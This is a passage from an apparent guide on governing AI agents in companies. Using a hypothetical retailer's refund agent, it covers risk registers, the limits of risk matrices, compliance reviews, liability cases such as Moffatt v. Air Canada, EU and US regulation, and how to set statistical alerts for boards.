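Companies outside finance more often start from two general standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". An AI inventory comes under "govern", but NIST leaves organisations to decide what to put in it and how to rate risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for a company's system for managing AI,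 and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. A company that follows the standard must assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. It must also assess the effects of its AI on individuals and society, which would include the customers whom the refund agent wrongly refuses. The MAS guidelines are more specific than the NIST framework about what to list and rate, so a company with no inventory may find them an easier place to start.

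### From a list of agents to a list of risks

A risk register lists events that could harm the company, unlike an inventory, which lists systems. "A model update makes the refund agent approve more refunds that it should refuse" is a risk and "Refund agent" is not, because only the first gives a cause and a result that someone can estimate and try to prevent. The same agent might need other entries for fraudsters who learn to deceive it and for unlawful refusals. Many low-risk agents won't need their own entry.

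Companies differ on where to put these entries. The *AI Risk Register Template* from Aona AI, a software supplier, is a separate register for AI, with categories such as data leakage and agentic AI and a field that links each risk to the inventory. IBM recommends adding AI subcategories to a company's existing risk categories, such as operational, cyber and third-party risk. IBM's approach suits a board better, because directors who want to know how much the retailer could lose on refunds need to see fraud by people and errors by the agent together. A separate register is quicker to set up, but it can easily become a technology department document that the managers who bear the losses seldom read.

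Either kind of register can hide a shared fault if it has one entry per agent. Suppose six of the retailer's agents run on the same rented model, and a bad update to the model would cost £900,000 per agent before anyone noticed. Six managers each record a 20% chance of losing £900,000, and none is alarmed. But a single update could affect all six agents, in which case the retailer faces a 20% chance of losing £5.4 million at once. The expected annual loss is the same whether the agents fail separately or together, so adding up the six entries wouldn't reveal the problem.

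The register therefore needs an entry for the model itself. Whoever keeps the register can sort the inventory by model, find the six agents, and ask their owners what each would lose if the model failed for all six on the same day. The technology chief is a better owner for this entry than any of the six managers, because she deals with the supplier and can move all the agents to an earlier version. Agents can also share other dependencies, such as a returns policy document or a program that sends payments. Under MAS's draft, institutions were to review the combined risk of all their AI periodically, and they need the inventory's record of dependencies to do so.

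### The refund agent's entry

An update that raised the refund agent's rate of wrong approvals from 0.5% to 5% would cost the retailer an extra £90,000 a day until someone found the fault. Suppose the customer-service director puts the chance of such an update at 20% in a year. Then

expected annual loss = chance in a year × extra loss per day × days until found

If the retailer finds the fault after 10 days, the expected annual loss is 0.2 × £90,000 × 10 = £180,000. If it relies on a quarterly report and takes 90 days, the expected annual loss is £1.62 million. The entry might look like this:

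| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model update makes the refund agent approve more refunds that it should refuse |
| Owner | Customer-service director |
| Inventory lines | Refund agent; the rented model it runs on |
| Chance in a year | 20% |
| Extra loss per day | £90,000 |
| Without the control | Found after 90 days; £8.1 million if it happens; £1.62 million a year expected |
| Control | Employees check a random 2% of decisions every day |
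| With the control | Found after 10 days; £900,000 if it happens; £180,000 a year expected |
| Action | Run a drill to test the ten-day figure by the end of March |

The control leaves the chance of a bad update at 20% and the daily loss at £90,000. It reduces the risk only by finding the fault sooner, so if the entry omitted the time to detection, a reader could not tell why the residual risk is lower. Every day of delay adds £18,000 to the expected annual loss. The four employees who check the sample cost about £120,000 a year, so bringing detection forward by a week covers their cost. In this example they bring it forward by 80 days, which cuts the expected annual loss by £1.44 million.

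The 20% is the least reliable number in the entry, because few companies have used agents long enough to know how often updates go badly wrong. If the true chance were 10% or 40%, the expected losses would halve or double. Detection time can change the expected losses ninefold, and the retailer can measure it. Staff could plant a realistic number of wrong approvals in the daily sample without telling the reviewers. They should then count the days until the agent is stopped, not just until someone raises the alarm, because losses continue while managers discuss what to do.

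Directors need to see the loss if the fault occurs as well as the expected loss. The retailer's expected loss of £1.62 million a year is an average. With 90 days to detection, the fault would cost nothing in most years and £8.1 million in one year out of five. A company that could comfortably absorb £1.62 million might have to cut its dividend to cover £8.1 million.

These sums leave out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund. A loss calculation would count those unpaid refunds as savings, so the register needs a separate entry for the number of customers unlawfully refused.

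### The trouble with risk scores

Many registers would reduce this entry to two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. Suppose that on the retailer's scale a likelihood of 3 means a 10% to 30% chance in a year. An impact of 3 means a loss between £500,000 and £5 million, and 4 means up to £50 million. Without the daily sample the risk scores 3 × 4 = 12, and with it 3 × 3 = 9. The sample cuts the expected loss by almost 90% but the score by only a quarter.

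Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such problems are built into the risk matrix, a grid that rates risks by likelihood and impact. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth. Very different risks can fall into the same cell, and a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one.

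One of Cox's examples is a two-by-two grid, with likelihood and impact each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both axes rates low, and a risk above 0.5 on one axis rates medium. If likelier events do less damage, so that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact, a risk with likelihood 0.375 and impact 0.375 rates low, with an expected loss of about 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.1 rates medium, although its expected loss is 0.065. Under this assumption, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the matrix. Cox called the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases. Such cases matter in practice because small mishaps are common and disasters are rare in most companies.

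Cox also pointed out that people can't rate impact objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so two competent assessors may give opposite ratings to the same risk. For the refund agent, an assessor who assumes quick discovery rates the impact 3, and one who assumes nobody will notice until the quarterly report rates it 4. Neither is wrong, but unless they record the detection time they assumed, nobody will know why they disagree.

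Defenders of the matrix reply that a large company has hundreds of risks and good figures for only a few. A precise probability for "customers lose trust in us" would be invented, but discussing whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 may bring out something that only one manager knows. Better scales also help. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommended logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or the loss by a fixed amount. If that amount is ten on both axes, adding the scores ranks risks roughly by expected loss, though two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind them.

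The defence is strongest where figures don't exist, but many do exist for an agent like this one. The retailer knows how many requests the agent decides, what they are worth and, from the daily sample, roughly how often it is wrong. A matrix is good enough for deciding which of 300 agents need a proper calculation, and MAS's materiality assessment could also be used for this. Multiplying its ratings for impact, complexity and reliance would only add a third crude scale to the two that Cox criticised. Once an agent is on the short list, its owner should estimate the loss in pounds.

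### When to rate a risk again

An annual review is too slow for an agent whose supplier may update its model without notice. ASIFMA told MAS that institutions find it hard to assess each change to suppliers' AI products because the changes are frequent and unannounced. According to Linklaters' summary, the MAS-led toolkit recommends recording changes so that people can trace and review them, but a company can do this only for the changes it knows about.

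The retailer can look for the effects of an update instead. Every morning, it could give a test copy of the agent the same 2,000 past requests, for which staff have already established the right answers. The agent would wrongly approve about 10 of them at its normal error rate, and about 100 if that rate rose to 5%. If the retailer caught a bad update within a day, the expected annual loss would fall to £18,000. The old requests wouldn't reveal a weakness to a new kind of fraud, so the retailer would still need the daily sample of live decisions. If errors clearly rise in either check, the owner should rate the risk again that day and cut the agent's refund limit while she does so.

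Other changes call for a new rating even when the model stays the same. If the retailer starts sending the agent 80,000 requests a day, the extra loss from a bad update doubles to £180,000 a day. If the retailer raises the £200 limit, more refunds will be at risk and their average size will rise. A new permission may create a risk that isn't in the register. If two of the four reviewers leave, detection will probably take longer, so the entry should be updated even though the agent is the same. When another department adopts the same model, the model's entry needs a new total.

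Retiring an agent requires a final update to both lists. Staff should cancel its access before they close its inventory line, or a forgotten credential may let other software act in its place. The register entry should stay open as long as customers can bring claims over the agent's past decisions.

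## Compliance reviews of what agents do

One job of a compliance review is to work out which of an agent's refusals are unlawful. Nobody can supply a number for the risk register's entry on unlawful refusals until then. The reviewer lists the laws that apply to each type of decision the agent makes, checks whether the agent follows them, and approves the agent or sends it back. The reviewer should come from the compliance function rather than customer service, whose director has 40,000 requests arriving every day and wants the agent running.

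### From a law to a piece of evidence

The refund agent approves requests, refuses them, asks for proof, and tells customers what they are entitled to. Suppose the retailer sells online in Britain. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer can usually reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. Separate regulations let online shoppers cancel most orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading customers about their rights, and the competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for doing so. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination against customers. This includes indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts people of one race, for example, at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify the rule.

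The reviewer ties each duty to a control, and each control to evidence that would reveal a failure:

| Duty | How the agent could break it | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund faulty goods rejected within 30 days | It blames the customer for the fault | An employee decides disputed faults | Results on past cases with known answers |
| Accept cancellations within 14 days | It demands a reason and refuses | Fixed-rule software approves these requests | A daily count of refused cancellations, which should be zero |
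| Do not mislead customers about their rights | It invents a deadline | A lawyer writes the wording on rights | A weekly sample of messages |
| Avoid indirect discrimination | It refuses more requests written in imperfect English | Paired tests before launch | Refusal rates for both versions |
| Make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers | It refuses a blind customer who sends no photograph | Customers can prove damage another way | A count of refusals for lack of a photograph |

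An entry such as "The agent treats customers fairly" would be useless in this table because no result could contradict it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, now gives American bank examiners similar advice. It suggests that a bank state an agent's limits in testable terms, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Evidence of human oversight needs the same precision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. A company needs to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what makes them step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

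The discrimination row is the hardest to fill in, because the retailer doesn't know its customers' race. Staff could take 1,000 past requests and rewrite each one in the English of someone still learning the language, keeping the facts the same. Suppose the agent refuses 100 of the originals and 130 of the rewritten versions. American regulators have long used a rough screen for hiring: a group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the best-treated group's. The agent's approval rates are 90% and 87%, so it passes easily. Yet it refused the rewritten requests 30% more often, though the facts were identical. The reviewer should choose the measure before seeing the results, or the company will be tempted to pick the one it passes.

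Amendments in July 2026 gave companies in the European Union a wider legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the American law firm Orrick. A company must show that using this data is strictly necessary, and must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data, such as rewritten requests.

### Approval, changes and live checks

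Before launch, the reviewer approves the agent for a stated purpose, with conditions if necessary. Mayer Brown reports the OCC's view that a bank may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose the refund agent starts offering store credit instead of cash. Customers may accept it gladly, but nobody has checked whether the agent makes the offer to people legally entitled to their money back.

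The approval should also list the changes that reopen it:

- A new model version could change any behaviour, so every test should run again.
- A new tool, such as a service that scores customers for fraud, could bring in someone else's bias, so the discrimination tests come first.
- New data, such as a revised returns policy, calls for a check of the consumer-law rows.
- Wider limits bring in different goods. At £500 instead of £200, the agent would handle washing machines, and disputes over repairs would become more common.

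A single validation may therefore not be enough, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes. Repeating the tests takes little work once staff have written them. The retailer could add the legal test cases to its morning run of 2,000 past requests, and a worse result would reopen the review even if the supplier had not announced a change.

Live checks for unlawful refusals need a different sample from the one used to measure losses. The employees who check 800 random decisions a day see about 80 refusals, and on average fewer than one of these is unlawful. If they checked 400 refusals and 400 approvals instead, they would see about four unlawful refusals a day, but only two wrong approvals instead of four, so the retailer would be slower to notice rising losses.

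When a check finds a breach, the reviewer should record it, look for others like it, and start repaying customers. British consumer law generally doesn't require a retailer to report itself, but financial firms must tell the FCA about significant breaches. Staff should keep the evidence for as long as customers can sue, which in England is usually six years.

### Why the company answers for its agent

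In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that customers had no reason to check one page of the site against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

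The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few lawyers would expect the separate-entity argument to do better elsewhere. Its legal basis is limited, however. Moffatt won because Air Canada had negligently misinformed him, and the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Good test results might have helped a company defend such a claim, but they wouldn't help the retailer against a customer with a faulty kettle, because her right to a refund doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness.

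*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claim is that the software disadvantages certain groups, even if nobody intended it to.

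Workday again asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin mostly refused. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and federal disability law may proceed, but Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The California claims can cover applicants and jobs outside the state. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the plaintiffs say the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Even if Workday loses, an employer that used the software could be liable for its own hiring.

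Some scholars doubt that the law can keep placing most of the responsibility on the company that uses an agent. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that liability for a human agent or a machine usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions someone took. The behaviour of AI that acts on its own is hard to foresee and control, and suppliers hold much of the knowledge about it. The scholars would keep the company using the agent primarily responsible but recognise the part developers and integrators play. Their argument is stronger for a freak event such as the PocketOS deletion than for refunds, since the retailer can already predict about 40 unlawful refusals a day from its own tests.

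### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, when the use is high-risk. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and scoring people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Its list doesn't include refunds for ordinary goods, so the retailer probably doesn't have these duties for its refund agent, but it would for an agent that screened job applicants.

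The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company deploying a system to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must ensure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and job applicants must also be told when such a system helps make decisions about them.

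The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The text of *Article 26* seems unchanged, since *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists 11 changes to the Act and none to that article. The requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says it took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reach the market after that date.

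Orrick adds that a high-risk system on the market before December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Launching an agent early to stay exempt is risky, because its model, tools and instructions change so often that one of the changes may count as substantial.

Companies can also take on heavier duties than they expect. A company that uses a general-purpose AI tool to build its own agent for sifting CVs becomes a provider, the Act's term for a developer, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). It must then assess the system's conformity, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. These duties still apply if an employee approves each rejection or the company divides the work among several agents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not change the classification,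 and draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat linked agents with a joint high-risk purpose as one system.

### Prosecutors' questions and personal accountability

After something has gone wrong at a company, the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* helps American prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. A revision in September 2024 added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask whether the company manages AI risk as part of its wider risk management, how it prevents deliberate or reckless misuse, and which controls ensure that it uses the technology only as intended. They may also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI. The retailer could answer that clerks would wrongly refuse 0.3% of requests and the agent wrongly refuses 0.1%, provided it had measured the clerks'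 error rate before they left. Prosecutors may also compare the technology a company devotes to finding business with what it devotes to controlling risk. A company might have to justify having only four people check an agent that does the work of 400.

The guidance concerns crime, so it matters more for an agent that pays foreign intermediaries or ships goods to sanctioned countries than for one that decides refunds.

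British and Australian financial regulators can also act against individual executives. Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England's supervisory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main technology supplier properly. An executive who accepts a model supplier's assurances without testing them would be in a similar position.

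Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. It requires senior executives to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. The firm must hold back part of a large bonus for years and reduce it if the executive fails in this duty. Regulators can also disqualify the executive.

Agents make it harder to find the responsible person. Reed and colleagues quote the FCA's *Mills Review* (2026), which warns of a gap between what AI decides and regulators' ability to identify who was responsible in practice. Naming an owner narrows the gap, but an owner who can't change the model, and isn't told when the supplier changes it, can fairly argue that no reasonable step was available. Regulators could reply that not using the agent until the contract granted those rights was a reasonable step.

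### American banks lose their rulebook

For 15 years, American banks had a detailed method for checking models, which regulators defined as quantitative tools that turn data into estimates. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the method in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The FDIC, the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

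Under SR 11-7, validation had three parts. For a model that estimates which borrowers will default, validators first examined conceptual soundness, asking whether the model's assumptions and data made sense. They then monitored the model in use, in case the bank started lending to different people. Finally, in outcomes analysis, they compared predictions with results. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, its developers had to explain the difference or rebuild the model.

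The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who could get a model changed. In the 2011 version, this depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus grew with the number of loans might be competent but would have poor incentives. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that the 2011 text therefore detailed reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers.

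Parts of this method work badly for agents. A lender can check a credit model against whether borrowers repay, but no later event shows whether an agent was right to refuse a refund, unless the customer complains, so someone has to judge a sample of decisions. Reviewers also have difficulty examining conceptual soundness when a supplier keeps its training methods secret. Effective challenge applies equally well to agents and other models, since it mostly concerns the people doing the checking.

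On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. It kept the three parts of validation but put less weight on the validators' independence. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act against lawbreaking or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance leaves banks to choose controls for AI agents through their own risk management. Singapore's MAS, by contrast, covers agents in its guidelines.

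The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Its chief executive, Rob Nichols, said in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the old guidance had created uncertainty and hampered innovation. The *American Banker* opinion piece accepts that the old framework didn't suit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents.

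In June, people familiar with the matter said that regulators were questioning banks about vendors, human oversight and kill switches, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, the questions covered how banks limit agents, approve and trace their actions, and shut them down, according to the Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Banks had no published account of a good answer to questions about agents.

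On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI. It focuses on the consequences of failure and how much an agent may do on its own, so a simple agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers human-controlled tools that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers highly autonomous systems that can affect customers or finances. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* still advises banks to pay close attention to it. That seems right, because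 the framework indicates what examiners will look at. It covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, and state bank supervisors issued a separate framework in September.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published its own request, which mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns technology examinations.

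### When a review is only paperwork

Both sides of the banking dispute complain about paperwork. Orrick notes industry complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at small banks, where staff spent time on scheduled validations and documents regardless of risk. The *American Banker* article raises a different concern, that a company can have an AI committee, a policy and a list of approved tools without ever finding out whether anyone follows the policy. It points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit.

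The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made a broader version of this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Courts and regulators reward companies for having compliance programmes but can see documents more easily than conduct, so companies have reason to invest in documents. AI makes this worse because a language model can write a plausible 40-page review in minutes, so a long review no longer shows that someone spent time on the question.

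An agent can be tested in ways that employees can't. Before it serves any customers, a company can run it through 2,000 past cases every morning, or give it the same request in two styles of English. A clerk couldn't get through that many cases, and she would notice the repeated request. The agent may fail these tests, so a review based on them produces results that its author doesn't control, as long as someone other than the agent's developers chooses the cases. The retailer can also test the reviewers by giving them a version of the agent with an instruction that breaks the 14-day cancellation rule and seeing whether they approve it.

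This reply doesn't cover laws that nobody thought to list. Knight Capital's certificates failed this way because the people responsible for them never considered that the order software might malfunction. Complaints can reveal what the list left out, so the reviewer should read a sample of the original complaints each month, including those the agent has marked as resolved.

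## What reaches the board, and when

A compliance reviewer who finds an unlawful refusal among the complaints can tell the customer-service director that afternoon, but the board may not hear about it for months, if at all. Reports of an agent's actions pass through several summaries before they reach the board, and each summary leaves something out.

### From the agent's records to the directors

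The reporting chain starts with the agent's own records. The refund agent records 40,000 decisions a day, and the customer-service team turns these records into operating measures, such as the average refund, the share of requests refused and the waiting time. The risk team uses these measures and sample checks to produce a few key risk indicators, which are measures with thresholds that trigger a report or an action. A risk committee of executives reviews the indicators for the whole company, perhaps once a month. It passes those it considers most important to a committee of the board, whose chair may have five minutes to tell the other directors about them.

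Suppose a change to the agent's instructions makes it refuse 60 more customers a day because they can't send a photograph. Many of them are blind. The agent's records include every refusal, but the operating measures show only that the share of requests refused has risen from 10% to 10.15%. The key risk indicator doesn't turn red until 12%, so it stays green, and the executives, who spend their meeting on red indicators, don't discuss it. The board committee receives a page that combines refunds with six other activities on one line, so the chair has nothing to tell the full board about the refusals. Nobody has hidden anything, but in 90 days the agent wrongly refuses 5,400 people.

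The problem would have shown up if someone had thought to count the refusals for lack of a photograph. Managers may also deliberately leave out or soften information if they expect a strict board to interfere.

Directors still need summaries, since they would learn very little from 3.6 million records. But each quarter, someone outside customer service could also pick ten refusals at random and give the board committee the customers' original messages and the agent's replies. Ten cases are too few to measure an error rate, but reading them may prompt directors to ask a question that none of the indicators would have raised.

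### Two pages on agents

Many boards already receive too much material about the past. Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026) reports a Board Intelligence survey in which 41% of respondents said their boards spend at least half of their meeting time reviewing past performance. Board Intelligence sells software for preparing board papers, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint, though few directors would want longer papers.

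Two pages are enough if the report leaves out low-risk agents and concentrates on those that can spend significant sums, make decisions about customers or do things nobody can undo. The first page compares results with the limits the board set. For the refund agent, it might contain these figures:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, estimated from a daily sample | 0.50% | 0.52% | Below 1% |
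| Worst week | 0.7% | 0.8% | Below 1% |
| Money lost to wrong approvals | £900,000 | £936,000 | Below £1.8 million |
| Customers unlawfully refused, estimated | 3,900 | 3,600 | Fewer every quarter |
| Unlawfully refused customers found and repaid | 700 | 900 | All whom staff can identify |

The rise from 0.50% to 0.52% is probably noise. If staff check 500 decisions a day, the quarter's sample is 45,000 decisions, and the true rate could lie between 0.45% and 0.59%. The report should give that range so that directors don't spend time discussing a change that may not be real. The worst week has its own row because a quarterly average can hide a serious fault. If the agent wrongly approved 0.5% of requests for 81 days and 5% for the last nine, the average would be 0.95%, still within the board's limit. The last two rows show directors that the retailer owes money to about 2,700 customers it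 hasn't found.

The second page, mostly prose, should cover which models, permissions and owners have changed since the last meeting, what went wrong, and how long each fault lasted. It should also set out what management plans to change next and any decisions it needs from the board. Directors want more of this forward-looking material in risk reports, according to the *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* from the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. The page should end with what management doesn't know, and could include an estimate of how many agents its searches have missed.

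PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide from the accounting and consulting firm, suggests different measures for the risk part of such a report, including the percentage of AI uses that have a risk rating, the percentage of high-risk systems that have passed testing, and the number of significant incidents that reached senior leaders. These help the board check whether managers are following the company's process. However, the retailer could have rated every agent and tested every high-risk one while the refund agent's error rate was climbing, so the board also needs to see results such as that error rate.

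### Why quarterly reports are not enough

The refund agent decides 3.6 million requests, worth about £180 million, in the 90 days between quarterly board meetings. A board that approves a factory in March can usually wait until June for an update on construction, but a refund agent that goes wrong in March will have repeated its mistake many thousands of times by then.

The delay can be longer than the gap between meetings, because staff need time to write the papers. If the figures close 20 days before each meeting, a fault that starts the next day will miss that meeting's papers and first appear in those for the following meeting, 110 days later. At £90,000 a day, that would cost the retailer £9.9 million. Monthly meetings would help only a little, since the agent decides 1.2 million requests in 30 days. Directors who met that often would also be doing management's job. Scheduled reports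 work well for trends and for deciding how much risk to accept. For sudden faults, the board needs event triggers, which are conditions agreed beforehand that prompt a report as soon as they occur.

### Calculating an alert

The customer-service director's staff check a daily sample, but an alert that might embarrass her shouldn't depend on their figures alone. Suppose the risk team also re-checks 500 decisions a day, chosen at random. At two minutes each, this takes about two people working full time. If the agent wrongly approves 0.5% of requests, the team should expect 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 errors a day.

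The actual number will vary by chance, so an alert at three errors would go off on almost half of all days. To choose a better level, the team can use the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs in a large number of independent cases. With an average of 2.5, the chance of finding exactly k errors is

P(k) = e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k ÷ k!

The chance of seven or fewer errors on a normal day is about 99.6%, so an alert set at eight would go off on about 0.4% of normal days, or once or twice a year. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the team would expect 25 errors a day. The alert would almost certainly go off on the first day, because the chance of fewer than eight errors would be less than one in 10,000.

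| Alert when the team finds at least | False alarms a year | Chance of an alert on the first day if the rate rises to 1% | Chance if it rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | 15 | 38% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 errors | 1.5 | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 errors | 0.1 | 3% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold of eight errors is reasonable for catching a sudden failure but poor for catching a slow decline. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the alert would take about a week on average to go off. The retailer could add a second alert at 30 errors in a week, when it normally expects 17.5. This alert would give a false alarm about once in five years and, if the error rate doubled, would go off in about four of every five weeks.

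The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error, which the experiments on human review make doubtful. If they noticed only half, they would find about 12 errors on the first day of a 5% fault, and the alert, set at eight errors, would still go off 93% of the time. It would be much worse at catching smaller rises in the error rate. The risk team can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers miss, then set the threshold accordingly. It should also expect more alerts when the work gets harder, as it might after Christmas, when many customers return gifts without a receipt.

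Some events should trigger an alert without a statistical threshold. For example, a single refused 14-day cancellation should be enough, because there should be none.

### Who should hear about what

An alert that gives 1.5 false alarms a year seems harmless, but a company with 30 such agents would have about 45 a year, nearly one a week. Directors who received them all would soon stop reading them, as Knight Capital's staff did with their 97 emails. PwC advises boards to set clear triggers for hearing about AI incidents, but leaves each company to decide who receives which alert. The retailer could divide them like this:

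| Event | Who hears | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Eight errors in a day's sample, 30 in a week, or one refused 14-day cancellation | Customer-service director and head of risk | The same day |
| A second sample confirms the rise, or the daily cap stops the agent | Chair of the board committee that oversees agents | Within 24 hours |
| The agent does something the board barred, pays out more than its daily cap, or leaves the retailer owing money to over 1,000 customers | Every director | Within 24 hours |

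When the first alert goes off, the customer-service director should cut the agent's refund limit and the risk team should check another 500 decisions. If the agent is working normally, the chance of reaching eight errors again is about one in 240. If the committee chair is alerted only when that happens, the chair would receive a false alarm about once in 160 years from this agent, or about once in five years from 30 such agents.

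When a daily cap stops the agent, the control has worked and only the chair needs to be told. If payments exceed the cap, the control has failed, and every director should know because other agents may depend on it. Directors should decide for themselves whether 1,000 customers is the right threshold. A bank might choose a lower number, since wrongly closing an account does more harm than paying a £50 refund late.

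Two people receive the first alert so that neither can quietly ignore it. In the *Teligent* case, one of the main reasons the claims against directors survived was that managers could choose whether and when to report. Automatic alerts remove part of that choice, although managers still influence what the company measures.

Alerts can also cause problems for directors. Each one is evidence that they knew something was wrong, and a chair who receives one may be tempted to take over management's work in customer service. The chair's job is to ask whether the agent has been stopped or put under tighter limits, who is investigating, and when the committee will hear the findings. The chair should also record the answers.

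In PwC's 2026 survey of American directors, 44% said their boards had clarified in the past year how they would hear about significant cyber incidents, according to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*. A company with such a procedure could extend it to incidents involving AI agents instead of writing a new one.

### What Australia's regulator found

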